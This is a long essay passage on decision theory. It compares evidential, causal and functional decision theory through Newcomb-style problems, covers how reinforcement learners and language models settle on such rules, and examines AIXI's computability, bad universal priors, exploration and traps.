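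Everitt and colleagues use the *toxoplasmosis problem* to counter the impression that EDT is the better theory because its agents leave Newcomb's problem richer. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. The agent must decide whether to pet an adorable kitten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all people have the parasite, and that 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people pet a kitten when they get the chance. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

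| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 | −0.2 × 10 = −2 |
| CDT | 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 |

The EDT agent leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that the agent has the parasite. The CDT agent pets it, because petting doesn't affect whether the agent already has the parasite. Formally this is Newcomb's problem with a threshold of one tenth instead of one thousandth. Most people's intuitions differ between the two cases, though, and FDT matches those intuitions. An FDT agent takes one box but pets the kitten, because the predictor's model computes the agent's decision function and the parasite does not.

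Philosophers used to tell this story with a genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Defenders of EDT developed a reply called the *tickle defence*, which Casper (2020) describes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. Suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet, and the agent notices the urge. From the urge alone, the agent can infer that it is 80% likely to have the parasite. If the few people who resist the urge are infected just as often as those who give in, the action adds no further information. Petting is then worth 1 − 8 = −7 and resisting −8, so the EDT agent pets the kitten after all.

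Casper notes that the defence fails for an agent that cannot observe its own urges, and for one that counts itself among agents who reason in a similar way. It also fails when the correlation is perfect. For example, an honest, all-knowing predictor might tell the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it has no lesion and won't. Nothing the agent notices about its urges can weaken this connection, so an EDT agent abstains. This case has the same structure as Evidential Blackmail.

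### One choice fits many agents

An observer who sees an agent pet the kitten therefore can't tell whether it is a CDT agent, an FDT agent or an EDT agent with good self-knowledge. Newcomb's problem doesn't help her either.

| Rule | Takes one box if | Takes both boxes if |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | it thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time | it puts her record down to luck |
| CDT | it gives more than 0.1% credence to a causal link | it is sure there is no link |
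| FDT | it thinks she models its reasoning | it thinks she goes by its birthplace |
| Lookup table | the entry reads "one box" | the entry reads "both boxes" |

EDT and CDT are both Savage's rule with a particular choice of $P_a$, so a difference in the world model can always offset a difference in the rule. A CDT agent will make all the same one-step choices as an EDT agent with beliefs $P(s \mid a)$ if it believes that each action *causes* the hidden states with those probabilities. Conversely, an EDT agent that believes its action is independent of the hidden state will choose as a CDT agent does. So the observer can infer the rule only if she already knows a lot about the agent's beliefs.

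The observer also needs to know what the agent wants. Schwarz points out that changing an agent's preferences can make it cooperate and resist blackmail while it still follows CDT. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever Twinky does. She can then stay silent for purely causal reasons. Similarly, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission refuses to pay a blackmailer.

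A lookup table can fit any set of answers. Twenty problems with two options each allow about a million patterns of choice, and a table with twenty entries can reproduce any of them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who sees only the policy cannot recover the other two without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any policy if the planner ignores rewards and always outputs that policy. They show that preferring simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does, does not solve this problem, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

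The repeat-or-switch policy from the coin machine illustrates the proof. An agent that follows it may want coins and pursue them by a crude method. It may also want nothing and run the policy blindly, or be a perfect maximiser that gets a point each time it follows the policy, or a perfect *minimiser* that loses a point each time. The last three explanations require only a description of the policy and a few more words. The first, more natural explanation has to describe both the coins and the crude method, so it is unlikely to be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that no amount of behaviour will supply these assumptions.

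Their division between goals and planning differs from the division between a decision theory and a world model, but both raise the same difficulty. Two unknowns combine to produce one visible result, and a change in one can hide a change in the other.

### What would narrow the options

An observer can learn more by changing the problem and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose she lowers the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 50% in small steps and the agent believes what she tells it. An EDT agent switches to both boxes at 50.05%. A CDT agent that is sure there is no causal link takes both boxes at every accuracy. A CDT agent that suspects a hidden link takes one box until she shows it in detail how the predictor works. She can pick out an FDT agent by keeping the accuracy fixed and replacing the predictor's model of the agent with a statistical rule about birthplaces.

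A sequence of linked choices can show more about the rule behind them than a single choice can. Casper describes an *insurance problem* in which more than 75% of smokers have a lesion and more than 75% of non-smokers lack it. Smoking is worth 1 without the lesion and −1 with it, and not smoking is worth 0 either way. After choosing, but before learning whether she has the lesion, the agent may take a bet. A smoker gains 0.50 from the bet if she has the lesion and loses 1.50 if she doesn't, while a non-smoker gains 0.50 if she doesn't have it and loses 1.50 if she does.

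An EDT agent doesn't smoke and takes the bet. A CDT agent that plans one step at a time and initially thinks it probably lacks the lesion smokes. It then learns from its own action that it probably has the lesion, so it takes the bet too. It ends up with −0.50 whether or not it has the lesion, since the bet cancels whatever smoking brought. This sure loss distinguishes it from an EDT agent. But a CDT agent that initially thinks it probably has the lesion doesn't smoke and takes the bet, just as an EDT agent does. An observer therefore has to know something about the agent's initial beliefs to tell which rule led to those choices.

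*Subjective Causality* (2024) shows what an observer could learn about one kind of agent from unlimited variation in the cases. If the agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility relative to a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function. With one further axiom, the causal model is unique, which is encouraging for an observer who wants to know what the agent believes about causes. However, the theorem covers only one-step decisions, in which the agent sets some variables, perhaps after a test. It also assumes the decision rule, because the axioms already describe an agent that evaluates actions as interventions.

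She can also ask the agent for its reasons, or examine how it works inside. Examining the mechanism is more reliable. It would immediately expose a lookup table, because a table has no step that uses the predictor's accuracy in a calculation. Reasons are easier to get from a person or a language model, but they help only if they influenced the choice.

### Learners that compare actions

Researchers have tried several of these methods on artificial agents, beginning with simple learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent through rewards, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It found that they learned the action with the highest expected utility. Later work showed that this result depends on what the predictor predicts, so it does not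 by itself show that such algorithms follow EDT.

In 2021, James Bell and three co-authors studied environments in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study's main result, which concerns *value-based* learners. These learners estimate the reward that follows each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In these environments they can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions still look best given that the agent is following it, and they may never reach the optimal policy.

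Newcomb's problem shows how this happens. Aryal and colleagues use smaller payoffs, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, not its individual choice. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$ and the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, she predicts one box with probability

$$x(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent starts by always taking one box. The predictor then fills the opaque box 90% of the time, and the agent earns $9 on average. Now the agent occasionally takes both boxes to explore. Its policy has barely changed, so the opaque box is still full about 90% of the time, and taking both earns about $10 on average. The agent therefore shifts towards taking both. As it shifts, the predictor fills the opaque box less often and both options earn less, but taking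 both always earns one dollar more than taking one. The agent ends up taking both boxes every time and earning $2 on average.

If the predictor had foreseen each individual choice with 90% accuracy, the same learner would have found that taking one box earned $9 and taking both earned $2, and it would have settled on one box. The learning rule is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the trained agent's choice learns at most which kind of predictor it trained with.

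Aryal and colleagues built an agent that avoids the trap by comparing whole policies. The agent uses *infra-Bayesianism*, an approach that lets it leave some uncertainties without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst case. In their test of Newcomb's problem, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal at these payoffs. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy.

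This is less of a test than it seems, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. They say it had nothing to learn. It also had no worst case to guard against, since everything was specified. The agent succeeded because it scored policies using a correct model of how the predictor responds to them.

Aryal and colleagues add that an EDT agent also takes one box here "but for a different reason", whereas their agent does so for the correct one. They can say this about their agent because they wrote its code. They could not infer the reason from its choices, since an EDT agent also switches at 0.55.

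### Language models, which give reasons

Language models can discuss these problems as well as face them. In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, for testing how models discuss them. They found that the models of the time differed widely in their attitudes, and that more capable models tended to be more favourable to EDT. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote himself. 407 of them have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory implies in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box, and have no agreed answers.

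A model might take both boxes out of conviction or because it misunderstood the problem, so it is important to keep the two kinds of question apart. Misunderstanding is now an unlikely explanation for the strongest models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. They also tested whether models' stated beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent, for instance whether a model gives a claim at least as much probability as the combination of that claim and another. Even the best models fell well short of perfect consistency. So a model can work out almost perfectly what each theory implies and still lack a single settled view behind its answers.

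*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports the clearest experiment on where such views come from. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. Both get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1.

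At each training step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to a prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15, about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15, about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection. This continues while the group is mixed, pushing it towards universal defection, where every answer scores 0, although universal cooperation would have given each answer 1. The value-based learner in Newcomb's problem went wrong for the same reason, which is that training compares one action with another while nearly everything that depends on the policy stays fixed.

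Training took 70 steps and changed Kimi's opinions about decision theory as well as its play. Over 1,000 samples, the model became 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. If Kimi had only memorised moves for stallholders, its answers to abstract questions would not have changed like this, so the moves and the opinions must have some common source in the model.

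But the source does not look much like a decision theory. The researchers asked the model whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. It said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. They also asked whether LessWrong, where most users favour cooperation in such cases, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. The model said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in none afterwards. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to argue itself into agreeing with the forum.

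The labels also don't always distinguish EDT from FDT, because the two theories give the same answer on many questions. An answer scored as "EDT only" may therefore come from a model that would reject EDT if asked about it by name. Outside CDT, Kimi mostly favored FDT and UDT rather than EDT, and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

The experiment covers only one model, in a setting the researchers designed to make the effect easy to observe. They think more varied training with several agents may push towards CDT much more weakly, and that developers could perhaps easily train the tendency away. Good answers about theory also don't guarantee matching behaviour. In pilot tests described in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab found that models seemed less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the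 two problems have the same structure. He also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

### Is there a fact about which function a system computes?

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which rule the agent follows, even if an observer may fail to discover it. An FDT agent must itself know which function it computes, and where else in the world that function is computed, before it can choose. MacAskill's example of two calculators, whose minus signs may or may not mean the same thing, suggests that there isn't always a fact about which function something computes.

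The worry is older than FDT. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, with enough freedom in matching physical states to computational ones, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Suppose a rock warms up over the morning. We could label its state at nine o'clock "considering the boxes" and its state at ten o'clock "taking one box", and then say that the rock has solved Newcomb's problem. We could just as well have labelled the second state "taking both boxes". If computation were only a matter of labels, an FDT agent could find its decision function in any object, but no object would compute that function rather than another.

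David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it would have passed through the right states given other inputs, not just the actual one. This requirement excludes the rock, which would have warmed up in the same way whatever problem it was given. But it doesn't exclude MacAskill's second reading of the foreign calculator, because under either reading the calculator would have given a suitable answer to any other sum.

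A defender of FDT can answer that the agent doesn't need to decide what the minus sign means. If one display shows a minus exactly when the other doesn't, we can predict each from the other under either reading. Similarly, an agent facing a predictor only needs to know how the contents of the box vary with its output, whatever notation the predictor's model uses.

But if any reliable relation between outputs is enough, the parasite seems to qualify too, since having it correlates with petting kittens. An FDT agent would then leave the kitten alone, and FDT would lose one of its main advantages over EDT. To keep both verdicts, FDT needs a principled distinction between computing the agent's function and merely correlating with the agent's choices. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a physical process that, like the lesion, influences people's choices and the contents of the box,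 and then makes it gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. At some point FDT has to switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference.

It is also unclear how much of the world shares the agent's function. Schwarz's example is a man who wonders whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he considers what would happen if *FDT* recommended having no children, he must suppose that his father probably had none and that he himself would then not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable. If he considers only what would happen if *he* were disposed to have none, his father's choice does not enter the calculation,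 and he stays childless. Schwarz suggests that FDT could use this narrower kind of supposition. It is also a possible one, whereas FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it does not have. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition, including that the opaque box contains a round square.

The abrupt switch in MacAskill's series may be the easiest of these difficulties to answer. EDT also switches abruptly, at an accuracy of 0.5005, and nobody counts that as an objection. An FDT agent that is unsure whether a process computes its function can assign a probability to it. Suppose the box's contents match the agent's choice whenever the process does compute the function, and are otherwise independent of that choice. The calculation is then the same as for CDT's hidden causal link, and the agent takes one box when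 the probability exceeds 0.001. A small physical change shifts the probability slightly, and changes the agent's choice only if the probability crosses that threshold. But this assumes there is a fact about whether the process computes the function. If MacAskill is right that in some cases there is no such fact, the agent has nothing to assign a probability to.

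## What can an unlimited agent achieve from outside a computable world, and where does it fail?

An FDT agent has to know what else in its world computes the same function as it does. If AIXI's world is computable, nothing in it computes AIXI's function, because no program can. When AIXI is outside its world, it learns to predict that world extremely well, but it may still keep choosing badly forever.

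### What AIXI learns

Suppose AIXI is in a computable environment $\mu$. Let $\xi$ be its weighted mixture of hypotheses and $\pi$ its policy. The *value* $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ is the average reward that $\pi$ will collect in $\mu$ after history $h$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with less weight on later rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite Hutter's theorem that

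$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability one as AIXI's history $h_t$ grows. In other words, the reward AIXI expects comes to match the reward it is going to get, whichever computable environment it is in.

This guarantee covers only the path AIXI actually takes. Its beliefs about buttons it never presses can stay wrong, and it needs those beliefs to decide which button to press. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that suits the coin machine. Suppose the left button now always pays half a coin. The right button pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and a whole coin from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the right button never paying, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ Each step of delay multiplies a coin's value to the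 agent by 0.9.

Always pressing left is worth 0.5 coins per step. Trying the right button at step 0, and going back to the left if it doesn't pay, is worth

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent experiments early on. But suppose it tries the right button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the right button never pays is now 102/103. Another try would be worth at most

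$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore presses left from then on. If the right button starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out. It predicts each half coin correctly and misses the other half forever.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that starts out not knowing its environment. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value still available to it. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between these values vanishes on average over time, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI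 eventually stops exploring in some of them.

### An environment that contains the agent's program

Computable agents have a further problem, which Lattimore and Hutter demonstrate with a diagonal argument.

1. Take any policy that a program can carry out.
2. Build an environment that contains a copy of this program.
3. At each step, the environment runs the copy on the history so far to find out which action the policy will choose.
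4. The environment pays 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

The environment is computable because the policy is. An agent that follows the policy gets no reward, although it could get a reward of 1 at every step by choosing a different action.

Suppose the repeat-or-switch policy always presses the right button first. The environment pays nothing for this press, so the policy switches to the left. The environment has predicted the switch and again pays nothing, and this continues forever. Someone who alternates between the buttons, starting on the left, collects a coin every time.

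The environment in this argument receives only button presses from the agent, as Alexei's console does, but it happens to contain the same program as the agent. Standing outside the world therefore doesn't protect a computable agent from prediction. This particular trick doesn't work on AIXI, because no computable environment can contain a program for it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, turn the argument around to prove that AIXI is incomputable, whichever universal machine it uses. Suppose a program could carry out AIXI's policy. We could then build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it gets no reward, and by the learning guarantee the reward it expects falls towards 0. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses,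 with a prior weight of, say, one in a million, and its weight has not fallen because it has predicted every percept correctly. AIXI must therefore expect a reward of at least one millionth from deviating. Eventually it expects less than that from the policy it follows, which contradicts the fact that AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that a computable agent might escape the diagonal argument by choosing at random, but they think this is unlikely to work. If there are two buttons, the environment can calculate how likely the policy is to press each one and pay a coin only for the less likely press. The policy then earns about half a coin per step at best, when a whole coin is available. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) also reports that no computable policy meets the strong standard in all computable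 environments.

A better reply, from Lattimore and Hutter, is that the hostile environment must be roughly as complex as the agent it contains. If describing the agent takes a million bits, this environment has a weight of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ in a Solomonoff-style average. Few worlds are likely to be so hostile to one particular agent, though a world with other learning agents in it might be. They also point out that we usually care about how an agent does in the near future, not only in the limit.

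### How closely a program can approach AIXI

Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI is at least limit computable, meaning that a program could approach its choices in the limit. They think an ideal that fails this test would be useless as a guide to practical research. They found that AIXI as originally defined, with an infinite future, fails it. On at least one universal machine, even a nearly optimal version is not limit computable. Hutter's own *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests otherwise, describing AIXI as "only asymptotically computable".

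Ties are one cause of the difficulty. A program can calculate better and better estimates of what each action is worth, and if one action is better, the estimates will eventually show it. But if two actions are worth exactly the same, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, and a program that always picks the action with the highest current estimate may never settle on one. Either choice would be fine, but the program cannot establish that the actions are tied.

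The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The program can then keep its current choice until another action looks better by, say, half of $\varepsilon$. As the estimates settle, it stops switching. An agent that falls short of the optimum by less than $\varepsilon$ is called *ε-optimal*. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses very little value.

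The other cause is that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop printing, which we can think of as worlds that end. Hutter's definition for an infinite future counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one button pays a coin and then the world ends, while another pays a hundredth of a coin and the world continues with no more rewards. By this definition, the agent should press the second button. The agent also has to judge whether a program will print forever, which is harder than judging whether it will print one more symbol.

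Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world later ends. With the new definition, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable on every universal machine. They prove that an exactly optimal one is still not computable, but their bounds leave open whether it is limit computable.

A program that approximates AIXI in this way can't compute how large its error is. An agent outside the world would avoid this problem if it had a *halting oracle*, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent could use it to compute exactly what ordinary programs can only approach in the limit.

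### When expected utility does not exist

These results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. De Blanc (2009) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that, under three main assumptions, an agent without such a limit may have no expected utilities to compare.

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower bound for that probability from the environment's description. Priors like Solomonoff's satisfy this.
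- Utility depends only on the sequence of percepts.
- Utility is *computably unbounded* from above. This means that, for any number, a program can find a finite run of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility, whatever follows.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined.

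This happens because payoffs can grow much faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose the agent's utility is the size of a single payout in coins. Adding forty characters to a program, at eight bits each, reduces the hypothesis's probability by a factor of about $10^{96}$, but forty characters are more than enough to write a payout of $10^{10^{100}}$ coins.

Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before stopping. De Blanc proves that $B(n)$ exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many $n$. For each $n$, there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then pays out $B(n)$. The reciprocals of these environments' probabilities grow no faster than some computable function of $n$. So for infinitely many of these environments, the probability times the payout is at least 1, and the sum that defines expected utility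 does not converge. Further observation doesn't help, because there will always be environments like these that match everything the agent has seen.

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the theorem. The agent could care about something other than its percepts. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the expected utility may still not exist. The agent could also consider fewer environments. It could have an incomputable utility function, since some of these are unbounded and still have finite expectations. The simplest option is a bounded utility function, which is what AIXI's rewards amount to. An earlier version of the work, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves for a related model that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

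Even with a bounded utility function, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility $1 - 1/n$ if it first presses the right button at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing gets 0, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and shows that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because an agent that waits a million steps has the same history until then as one that waits forever, yet their utilities differ by almost 1.

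Moving the agent outside the world solves none of this. De Blanc's theorem concerns the agent's beliefs and utilities, so the terms of its expected utility have no finite sum even if the agent can add infinitely many of them at once.

### Bad universal priors

The length of a hypothesis as a program, and so its weight, depends on which universal machine runs it. For prediction, the choice of machine is fairly harmless. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, switching from machine $U$ to machine $V$ changes the probability of any string $x$ by no more than a constant factor:

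$$c \, M_U(x) \le M_V(x) \le C \, M_U(x).$$

Enough data will overcome any such factor. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors* that nothing similar holds for AIXI's actions.

In the original coin machine, the left button pays with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.3. For simplicity, suppose the agent knows these odds and has only two hypotheses. The *ordinary* hypothesis is that the machine always pays at these odds. The *hell* hypothesis is that the first press of the left button will stop all payments forever. The agent assigns the hell hypothesis a prior probability of 10/11.

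| | Ordinary (1/11) | Hell (10/11) | Expected coins per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Press left | 0.8 | 0 | about 0.07 |

The agent presses right. Both hypotheses give this press the same chance of paying, so their probabilities are still 10/11 and 1/11 after a million presses. The agent is right about everything it sees, yet it earns 0.3 coins per step when it could earn 0.8. A constant factor is harmless in prediction because the data test every hypothesis that predicts something different. Here, the only test is pressing the left button, which the agent doesn't do because of its belief in hell.

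Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind *dogmatic* and show how to build one for AIXI around any computable policy $\pi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing after the first deviation. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It counts as a universal prior because it still gives positive weight to every environment that $\xi$ does. While the agent obeys, the weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Deviating is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and AIXI will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio is 10 to 1, as in the example.

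They also construct an *indifference prior* for an AIXI that lives for $m$ steps. The prior's machine first reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. The agent's actions therefore make no difference to the percepts it expects, so every policy is optimal.

These priors undermine the usual reasons for calling AIXI optimal. As *From AGI to ASI* notes, Shane Legg and Hutter used the weighted average reward that AIXI maximises as a measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest score if the same universal machine defines both the agent and the test, but if the machines differ, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score.

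AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give reward 1 forever if the agent chooses $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since it only needs to store one finite history and one action.

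Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and the indifference machine has no program shorter than $m$ bits. But we can't easily dismiss these as machines nobody would choose, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a little extra code, but then we have to choose the standard machine. The dogmatic machine also needs only four extra bits to run ordinary programs when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

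Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice of machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and proves that, if this prior includes all universal machines, the resulting class of priors is the same as before. To exclude the bad priors, we would have to restrict how we weight the machines.

AIXI does well in some settings regardless of which universal Turing machine defines its prior. If it maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishments don't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit also learns to act optimally in *ergodic* Markov decision processes, where it can recover from any mistake. In general, though, even an AIXI outside the world with unlimited computation could have a dogmatic prior, and it would calculate exactly how much reward it expected to lose by disobeying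 that prior.

### Exploration and traps

The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. The bursts become rarer but longer, so the agent eventually tests any alternative that would do better within a fixed number of steps. If it discounts the future at a constant rate, it achieves weak asymptotic optimality in all deterministic computable environments. If the discounting instead gives enough weight to the distant future, no agent, computable or not, can meet even this weak standard in all of them.

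Other remedies have the agent choose more carefully what to explore. Meulemans and colleagues recommend Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that an optimistic agent eventually becomes optimal, but only for finite classes of environments.

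Lattimore and Hutter had also proved that no agent whose policy fixes one action for each history can meet the strong standard. Such an agent would have to stop exploring, and the environment could then change unnoticed. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, explores at random with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It meets the strong standard if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

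Exploration is dangerous if the environment contains *traps*, situations that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose an agent has one of two machines and doesn't know which. On the first machine, pressing left first brings a coin at every later step, and pressing right first brings nothing ever again. On the second, the effects are reversed. No first press is right for both machines. Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which machine it has until after the first press, which it can't undo.

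An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite this kind of failure. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, because no policy would do better from there. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent cannot secure almost the maximum reward forever. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability one, make every conceivable event either happen or become permanently out of reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction, which we can define as zero reward forever, even without physical damage.

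The proof uses an environment identical to the real one until the agent has tried some course of action one more time than it ever actually does. After that, the environment always gives the maximum reward. This environment is computable, so the agent has to allow for it, and must therefore keep trying everything it keeps having the opportunity to try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of springing a trap, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. The weak standard leads to nearly the same result.

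Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. This defence is strong if the danger is real, but an agent with a dogmatic prior stops for the same reason. Such an agent cannot test whether its belief in hell is true without taking the action it fears.

They propose Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn by deferring to the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor need not be an expert, but Mentee's safety depends on the mentor not leading it into a trap, and Mentee cannot work out by computation alone whether the mentor can be trusted.

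## What should an unlimited agent outside a computable world do in Newcomb's problem?

No computable environment can contain a program for AIXI. This looks like an advantage in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor in such an environment cannot run a copy of AIXI to foresee its choice. A thought experiment that extends this idea leads to the conclusion that an unlimited agent outside the world should take both boxes, and that only weaker agents need a decision theory.

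### Agent A and the two boxes

The argument has six steps.

1. Agent A plays a very sophisticated video game. The game is computable, and A affects it only by pressing buttons.
2. A can compute things that no program can. It can carry out Solomonoff induction, draw random numbers and think for as long as it likes between presses. It maximises a utility function $U$, which is a computable function of the state of the game.
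3. In the game, A meets a predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing whether other players will take one box or both. She has already filled the boxes. One button takes only the opaque box and another takes both.
4. The predictor is part of a computable game, so she cannot simulate A.
5. A's choice therefore has no bearing on what is in the boxes. If A switched buttons at random at the last moment, the contents would stay the same.
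6. So A should take both boxes.

In general, A works out

$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{input})\,U(x)$$

for each button, where $x$ ranges over the states of the game, and presses the button with the highest total. In this case it is probably the button for both boxes. If A takes only one, this is because it doesn't know enough about the set-up.

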